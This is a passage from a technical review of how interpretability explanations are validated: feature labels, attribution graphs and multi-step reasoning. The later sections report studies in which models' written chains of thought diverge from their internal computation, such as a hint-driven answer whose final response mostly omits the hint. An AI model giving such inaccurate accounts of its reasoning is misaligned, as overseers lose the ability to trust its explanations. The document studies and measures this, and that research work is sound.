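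The feature with two meanings is either a bad feature or a feature with a bad label, depending on whether one feature may have unrelated meanings. Puri and colleagues allow this as long as the label lists them all, so "rather than, and recipes" would be a good label. A researcher who wants each feature to stand for one thing would consider it a fault in the dictionary.

Their results also include a small replacement experiment, with two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and two ways of labelling. The table shows average clarity.

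| Labels | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| From Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| From Puri and colleagues' procedure | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Changing the labels raised clarity by 0.14 with the smaller dictionary and 0.17 with the larger one, so the effect depended little on the dictionary. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Puri and colleagues had used their own scores to improve their prompts. The larger dictionary scored lower with both sets of labels, but its features aren't necessarily worse. Puri and colleagues suspect that its features reflect finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. If so, the change of dictionary caused a fault in the labels.

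In another test, they varied only the model that writes the labels. Clarity rose from 0.39 with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, to 0.58 with GPT-4o mini, but only to 0.61 with GPT-4o. This suggests that a stronger model would add little unless it also got better evidence, such as more example texts or information about how the feature affects the output.

### Testing descriptions on fixed groups

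In an attribution graph, researchers usually group features before describing them, so a bad description can also come from a bad group. ADAG, the automatic pipeline by Arora and colleagues, has separate scores for the two steps. For grouping, they measure three things:

- whether features resemble the others in their group more than those in other groups, judged by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote;
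- how uneven the groups are in size;
- how often two features in the same group have opposite effects on every candidate output.

These scores can conflict. On the capital-city questions, with 64 groups, the method Arora and colleagues chose scored 0.19 on resemblance and had almost no opposing pairs. Another method scored 0.27 on resemblance, but 5.2% of its pairs were opposed and its group sizes were about five times as uneven. One reason for their choice is that opposing features partly cancel out when researchers intervene on the group. But the scores measure whether the groups have convenient properties, not whether they match the model's own variables.

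To test descriptions separately, they used eight groups of neurons that experts had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert and a language model described each group from the same examples. Language models then used each description to predict how strongly each input token drives the group and how the group affects each candidate output. The scores are the average correlations between these predictions and the real values.

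| Description written by | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model. It wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each group, and Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring one, an advantage the expert didn't have. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so its descriptions may have suited it better than they would suit a person. There are also large differences between groups that the averages don't show. For the inputs to the "say Austin" group, the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

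Holding the groups fixed still helps locate one fault. ADAG's grouping had merged Dallas and Texas into one cluster. The experts had kept them apart, and the model's descriptions of both groups scored at least 0.87 on inputs and outputs. So the describing step could handle the two concepts separately, and the grouping step caused the merger. But the experts' groups are a reference rather than ground truth, because the experts already knew the two-step account they were looking for.

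### When the reference is wrong

A replacement test can identify the wrong stage as the cause if the reference contains errors. In the manual check of 100 zero-scored explanations from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the reference label was at fault in 43.5% of cases and the judge in 11%. Ordinary errors by the explaining model accounted for 27%. In another 18%, the feature was active too rarely to describe well.

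One of the features was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its reference label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explaining model described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. That description is much closer to what the feature responds to, but it scored zero because it didn't match the reference. The reference labels also scored 43.3 out of 100 at predicting activations, while the best explaining model scored 45.6, although it had learned from labels of the same kind.

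Sorting errors by hand takes fewer resources than replacing whole stages, and it gives a reason for each error. But this check covered only explanations that scored zero. A wrong explanation that matches a wrong reference label gets a high score, so it never enters the sample. This could happen fairly often, since the explaining model was trained to imitate the labelling pipeline and may have learned its mistakes. The percentages therefore can't be used to correct the model's overall score. Checking some high-scoring explanations would show how many of them are correct.

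The boundaries between the categories are also debatable. The paper counts the 18% as errors by the explaining model, but those features were active less than 0.001% of the time. With so few examples, a person might not have explained them any better, and one could reasonably attribute the errors to the dictionary for including such rare features.

### Sorting a whole dictionary by fault

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a visual tool for sorting features by fault on a larger scale. They tested it on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had each written an explanation of every feature, and each explanation had three automatic scores. The user works through three stages:

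1. Structural soundness: compare pairs of similar features and look for concepts that the dictionary has divided arbitrarily.
2. Explanation adequacy: compare the remaining features' example texts with their explanations.
3. Failure attribution: for each poor explanation, decide whether the explainers missed a pattern or the examples have no pattern.

Every feature ends up in one of five categories. Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours and assigned 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand. Classifiers trained on their decisions then sorted the rest.

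| Category | Where the fault lies | Features assigned, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Dictionary | 18 to 57 |
| Well-explained | No fault found | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Missed syntax, such as a shared prefix | Explainers | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context, such as a shared topic | Explainers | 243 to 731 |
| Noisy activation, with no clear pattern | Dictionary | 7,123 to 7,613 |

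Comparing pairs of features revealed faults that can't be seen in a single feature. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each explanation was accurate, but together the features divided the words in a way that makes little sense.

All three researchers identified noisy activation as by far the most common fault. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than giving the explainers better prompts.

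They checked the sorting against reference answers for the 233 features that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. One of the paper's authors decided these answers after consulting Claude Opus 4.8, so they are not independent ground truth. The score is F1 averaged over the five categories.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One researcher plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
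| Two researchers plus classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three researchers | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement in this table comes from replacing the classifiers' decisions with ones the researchers made by hand, rather than from pooling opinions. The researchers' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. When all three researchers are combined, each of the 233 features has a decision made by hand, so the classifiers' decisions are no longer used. Replacing them produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of 9.

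A rule based only on automatic scores identified 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The researchers' classifiers identified 67% to 87% of them. A feature can evidently get an acceptable score even when a person sees no pattern in it.

The claim that the dictionary causes most failures is less secure. "Noisy activation" means that a researcher saw no pattern in 20 example texts. The feature might have several clear meanings, or its activations might share an effect on the output, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both cases may need their own category. Each researcher put only 16 to 25 features in this category by hand, and the unreliable classifiers added the other 7,000 or so. Researchers could run a replacement test on a sample of the "noisy" features by giving the explainer more texts, along with the output words each feature promotes. If a feature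 then got an accurate label, the dictionary was not at fault for that feature.

This conclusion also seems to conflict with the manual check of zero scores, where bad reference labels were the largest category. But the manual check started with explanations that had failed, while the other study started with a whole dictionary. A vague label on an incoherent feature could also count as a noisy label in one study and as noisy activation in the other.

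### Whether agreement means correctness

With no correct labels to compare against, Kim and colleagues use agreement between the three explainers as a sign of reliability. They split each explanation into phrases, put phrases with similar meanings into clusters, and calculate

S = (1/3) × Σ wₖ(nₖ − 1)/2

where nₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in cluster k. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1, and wₖ is the weight in the cluster. If all three explainers give the same single phrase, S is 1. If two agree and the other gives something different, S is 0.33.

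Agreement is strong evidence only if the explainers make their mistakes independently. In another invented example, each of three explainers labels 80% of features correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about only 0.8% of features, and at most about 1.5% of unanimous labels are wrong. But if the example texts mislead all three in the same way for 10% of features, and the remaining errors are independent, about 14% of unanimous labels could be wrong even though each explainer is still right 80% of the time.

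The explainers are likely to share errors because they have similar training and work from similar evidence. If every example contains "rather than", all three may reasonably label the feature "comparison". Puri and colleagues warn that a model may also name only the concept when a feature responds to it in English, but mention the language when a feature responds to the same concept in another language. Three explainers with this bias would all omit the restriction to English.

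The odd-one-out test may have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose compared how several language models and a person scored the same 56 features. The four strongest models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, but at 0.77 to 0.84 with the person's. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could noise, because the person saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and the models saw 100.

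Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers can share biases, and added the automatic scores partly as a safeguard. However, two of the researchers largely ignored the scores, and the third looked at them but never changed a decision because of them. Agreement between explainers also influenced one researcher, who read the shared phrases before the example texts and later changed three features to "well-explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first suggestion one receives. The two who studied the examples first did not show this bias.

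Users can avoid some of this by writing down their own interpretation before they see the explanations. Giving the explainers different evidence would also help. For instance, one could see the texts that activate a feature and another the output words it promotes. If both arrived at "Texas", their agreement would be less likely to come from a misleading set of texts. Adding a fourth model that reads the same texts would help much less, because the texts could mislead it in the same way.

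## Validating explanations of multi-step reasoning

An explanation of multi-step reasoning has to be right about every step and how the steps connect, so it can be wrong in more ways than an explanation of a single prediction. A language model can take the steps within one forward pass, a single run through its layers that produces one token. With the Dallas prompt, for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Austin before it writes anything. A model can also write the steps out before its answer, as a chain of thought. Each token then comes from its own forward pass, which can draw on all the earlier text.

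When a model reasons without writing out its steps, nobody has labelled the intermediate results. If the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher has to guess that "Texas" is an intermediate result and then look for it in the activations. A chain of thought names its intermediate results, but it isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. A model can write "Dallas is in Texas" and still get "Austin" some other way.

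Written steps also spread the computation over many tokens, while an attribution graph covers the prediction of only one. The graph for a late token starts from the words already in the text and leaves out the computation that produced them. If an early step contains a mistake, the graph for the final answer can be accurate without showing where the mistake came from.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a method explains each step correctly with probability r, and its errors on different steps are independent. The chance that it gets all n steps right is

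P(all correct) = rⁿ

With r = 0.95, this is 86% for three steps and 60% for ten.

Errors at different steps often won't be independent. If one missing dictionary entry spoils every step in the same 5% of explanations, the other 95% are right throughout. When each of ten steps is right in 95% of explanations, the share with every step right can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same explanation, to 95%. Only testing whole explanations can narrow this range.

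The reliability of a step can also depend on the length of the chain. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work out arithmetic expressions step by step. With three operators (plus, minus or times), the model's final answer was right 94.8% of the time, which implies about 98.2% reliability per operator. The table shows the accuracy this predicts for longer expressions.

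| Operators | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 88.4% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 52.8% |

The steps in longer expressions seem harder, perhaps because the numbers are larger and there are more brackets to track. Measuring reliability only on short problems would have greatly overestimated it for long ones.

Testing steps separately has a similar weakness. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that combine two to four facts. Even when Llama 3 8B answered correctly about every fact separately, it got only 59% of the two-fact questions and 41% of the four-fact questions right. A circuit that explains how a model completes "Dallas is in the state of" may therefore not explain how it handles the same step in a longer question.

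### Recalling the middle fact or skipping it

Researchers call the middle item in a two-step question the bridge entity. In the Dallas question it is Texas, because whoever wrote the question joined two facts about Texas. A person would get from Dallas to Austin through Texas, but the model may instead have learned a direct association, for instance from texts that mention both cities. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

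Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) showed in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that it isn't enough to rule out memorised answers by asking only questions whose two facts never appeared together in training. They trained small transformers on separate made-up facts with the same structure as "Dallas, state of: Texas" and "Texas, capital of: Austin". They also included examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity, the equivalent of Texas here. The models could then answer combined questions they had never seen, which they couldn't do without the repetition examples.

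The simplest of these models has a single layer that adds up a list of scores for each input token and outputs the item with the highest total, so it cannot look up one fact and then another. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern that Lin and colleagues found.

| Input token | Texas | Austin | California | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| state of | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
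| capital of | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With only "Dallas" and "state of" in the input, Texas has the highest score. Adding "capital of" raises the scores of both capitals equally, and Austin then has the highest score because "Dallas" already favoured it slightly. Adding the scores produces Austin without any step that looks up the capital of Texas.

Training links "Dallas" to "Austin" because it favours solutions in which tokens share patterns of scores. The token "Texas" comes to raise the scores of both "Texas" and "Austin". Since "Dallas" also has to raise the score of "Texas", it comes to raise the score of "Austin" too. "Texas" still gets a fairly high total score for the full question, so a researcher who searched for the bridge entity would find it, even though it plays no part in producing "Austin".

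GPT-2-style transformers, which have enough layers for two steps, showed similar score patterns. Their accuracy also fell much as the simple model's did when Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations, which suggests that they relied on the same shortcut. The result shows that direct recall can look like two-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text works this way, because these models were trained only on such facts.

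### The order in which answers appear

If a model works through a question step by step, the bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation from the question into a placeholder in another prompt and has the model complete that prompt with a description. If the description mentions Texas, the activation counts as containing Texas. They looked for the first bridge entity at the end of the question's subject ("Dallas") and for the answer at the end of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each became readable.

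The table shows how often the answer came first in Llama 3 8B, among questions that the model answered correctly and for which both items were readable.

| Facts combined | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% |

This is evidence against a strict step-by-step order, at least for the longer questions. The evidence is weaker for two-fact questions like the Dallas one. On those, the bridge entity became readable around layer 5 on average and the answer around layer 10, and Liu and colleagues report no inversion.

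Patchscopes shows when it can read an entity from an activation, but the model may be able to use that entity earlier. It can also name an entity by chance, because its descriptions of early layers are noisy and often mention common entities such as countries. On four-fact questions, the average order in Llama 3 stayed inverted after Liu and colleagues filtered out the descriptions least similar to the question. Counting how often the answers to other questions appear equally early would also help.

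An answer that becomes readable early may also have little effect on the output. Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject in one run, then used activations from that run to replace those at the end of the question in another. When they did this in early layers of GPT-J, an older model, it affected the final answer more than the same replacement at the subject. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker than at the subject. Yet on four-fact questions, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity on average in Llama 3, and after it in GPT-J.

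Liu and colleagues propose that a model uses several routes at once:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × ΠP(each step) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

Suppose the stepwise route, which goes through Texas, has a weight of 0.6 and gets each of its two steps right with probability 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and is right half the time. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Since both routes contribute, a researcher needs to know how much of the answer came through Texas, not just whether the model used it, and finding Texas in the activations isn't enough to determine how much.

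### Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

For written steps, Zhao and colleagues at Meta tested whether attribution graphs reveal which steps are wrong. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace the MLP in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder.
2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each written step.
3. Prune the graph and summarise it in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, how densely they connect and how certain the model is of the next token.
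4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to label each step as correct or incorrect. For arithmetic and Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), they also used a program to check whether the expression remaining after the step still had the right value, and kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. For GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they used only the Llama model's labels.

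When people labelled about 700 of the arithmetic and Boolean steps, they agreed with the judge on 84.1%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.26. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues removed all these steps from the data, so the remaining labels are probably more reliable than those in the sample. As a result, they also never tested CRV on errors that carry forward.

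The table compares CRV with the best of ten simpler methods, which use the model's output probabilities or its activations. AUROC is the same AUC score used for feature labels, shown here in percent, so random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best simpler method, AUROC | CRV, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
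| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

CRV is clearly better at ranking steps, but because errors are rare, most of the steps it flags would be correct. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, 120 of them wrong, it would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument because it takes too much computation for routine checking.

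These results don't validate the graphs, because the labels record whether a step is correct, not how the model computed it. "15 + 7 = 22" gets the same label whether the model added the digits or recalled the sum. Graphs could misdescribe the computation and still differ between correct and incorrect steps, for example because harder problems activate more features and lead to more errors.

Most of CRV's performance doesn't depend on how the features connect. Without the measures of the graph's connections and paths, its AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 92.47 to 90.89. The graph also traces the prediction the model makes at the end of a step, when the mistake is already in the text, so it may partly show how the model processes a mistake rather than how it made one. Graphs from just before the step did worse on arithmetic (85.95) but equally well on GSM8K (70.32). Repeating the experiment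 with partly random transcoders would show how much of CRV's performance depends on features the transcoders learned.

Classifiers trained on one task transferred poorly to others. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best simpler method, and the one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different signs of error. The classifiers may also have learned something specific to each data set, such as the size of the numbers. A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, which fits both explanations.

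The interventions are better evidence about the computation. On 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced it to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

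This is evidence that the multiplication feature influenced that step. But two successes don't show how often the method works, and suppressing the feature might favour addition whether or not it caused the original mistake. A fuller test would suppress the same feature where multiplying is right, and suppress other equally active features where multiplying is wrong.

Explaining a wrong chain of thought also requires finding where it first went wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on a correct path. Across four benchmarks, they found both in only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures. They then traced why the model preferred the wrong token in these cases, but many of the maths errors remained unexplained. In one, after "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", the model preferred 0 to the correct next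 digit, 1. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons, and they leave failures that build up over several steps to future work.

### When written reasoning and internal evidence disagree

Other researchers compare the written steps with evidence from inside the model. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions that require combining two facts. The models had to name the bridge entity, which links the two facts, while working out the answer. The researchers checked whether the text named the annotated bridge entity and whether a probe could detect it in the activations. They applied the probe to one layer at the last token of the subject, both in the question and in the first written step.

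| Model | Text and probe | Probe only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% |

The last column includes cases where the text and the probe both gave the same wrong bridge entity. Hong and colleagues score the match by averaging F1 for using the expected strategy and F1 for not using it. Across these questions and two other tasks, the scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement.

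Hong and colleagues interpret the "text only" cases as a sign that the models name a bridge entity but reach the answer by a shortcut. The probe may also have missed the entity, since the model must have produced the name somewhere, perhaps in another layer or at a later token. Once the name is in the text, the model can use it for the next step. That would be real two-step reasoning, even though the probe would find nothing at the subject.

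One of their own tests gives some support to this reading. In cases where the text and probe came to agree after further training, they replaced the bridge entity's activation with that of a different entity. Before that training, the replacement changed the output 61.2% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, in the most common type of these cases, the text had named the bridge entity but the probe had not found it. If the models had not used the bridge entity, the replacement should have had little effect, although replacing an activation can also change the output simply by disrupting the model.

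Checking the probe against another tool didn't settle the matter. A different method of reading the activations agreed with the probe on 86% to 92% of questions, but mostly because neither found a bridge entity. Two tools that each reported a bridge entity at random for 15% of questions would agree about 75% of the time.

Changing a written step tests more directly whether the model uses it. To work out 39 × 44, a model writes the partial products 156 and 1,560 and adds them to get 1,716. If a researcher changes 156 to 160, a model that adds the written numbers should give 1,720, while one that recalls the answer should still give 1,716. Qwen3-8B followed such changes on 66.3% of problems. The larger Qwen3-14B was more accurate but followed them on only 45.6%. Part of this difference could come from models correcting the altered number, which would produce the same answer as recall.

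The result can also depend on which part of the text counts as the reasoning. In another test, Hong and colleagues added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions and let Qwen3-8B write a long reasoning trace. When the probe indicated that the hint had driven the answer, the model acknowledged the hint somewhere in the full text 91% to 93% of the time, but in the final response after the trace only 24% to 41% of the time.

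Hong and colleagues also trained the models to make the text and the probe agree, which increased agreement in most settings. For multiplication, the training seems to have changed the computation. Among problems that moved toward agreement, altering the partial products changed the output 72% of the time after training, up from 29%. For the two-fact questions, the most common change in Qwen3-8B was that the text stopped naming the annotated bridge entity. If the model had been using that entity and the probe had missed it, the training rewarded a less accurate explanation.

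*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan et al., 2026) uses attribution graphs to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. Its tool, CIE-Scorer, builds a small graph for each sentence of the reasoning, then measures the distance between the sequence of graphs and a representation of the sentences. A large distance is meant to show that the text doesn't reflect the computation. On questions about common misconceptions, CIE-Scorer classified 78% of the reasoning correctly, compared with 68% for CRV.

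However, "correctly" here means in agreement with human labels, and the annotators judged the reasoning from observable signs, such as whether it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Shen and colleagues also trained the distance to be small for text labelled faithful and large for text labelled unfaithful. The tool may therefore predict human judgments well, but the distance doesn't independently measure the gap between the text and the model's computation.

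### A validation plan for one two-step question

A researcher could start with three hypotheses about how a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model may identify the state and then recall its capital, it may recall Austin directly from Dallas, or it may do both. All three hypotheses predict the answer "Austin", so tests to distinguish them have to change something inside the model.

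The researcher would use other cities and states to find the features that represent the state, then fix the layers, token positions and strength of the intervention before testing Dallas. An interchange intervention can then replace the features for Texas with those for California.

| Test | Two steps | Direct recall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento gains, but Austin stays likely |
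| Remove the state | Austin no likelier than other capitals | Austin | Austin the same or less likely |
| Replace Texas with California and ask for the state's largest city | Los Angeles | Houston | Los Angeles gains, but Houston stays likely |

The question about the largest city checks that the swap transfers the state and not a finished answer such as "Sacramento". Four controls would make the results easier to interpret:

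- Make the same replacement in "Dallas is in the state of". The answer should become "California".
- Make it in a question about Dallas's American football team. The answer should still be "Cowboys", because it depends on the city and not on the state.
- Replace the state with the one from a prompt about Houston. The answer should still be "Austin".
- Make a random change of the same size. The answer should usually still be "Austin".

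If the model still answers "Texas" in the first control, the intervention missed the state, and an unchanged "Austin" in the main test is not evidence of direct recall. This control would have helped interpret Arora and colleagues' result, where "Austin" stayed the most likely answer after they zeroed the "Dallas Texas" neurons. If the model could still name the state after the same ablation, the removal was incomplete. If it couldn't, direct recall becomes more likely, but the model might still use a copy of the state elsewhere when answering the longer question, so the researcher should try other layers and positions before accepting that conclusion.

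The researcher should repeat the tests on many cities and report the results for each one, because a model may recall the capital directly for famous cities and work in two steps for obscure ones.

To test the written version of the question, the researcher can let the model write "Dallas is in Texas", change "Texas" to "California" and have the model continue until it names the capital. "Sacramento" would show that the model uses the written step. "Austin" could mean that the model recalled the capital directly or that it detected the false statement. Detection is less likely with a little-known town. If the model goes on to write that the town is really in Texas, the researcher should count the case separately.
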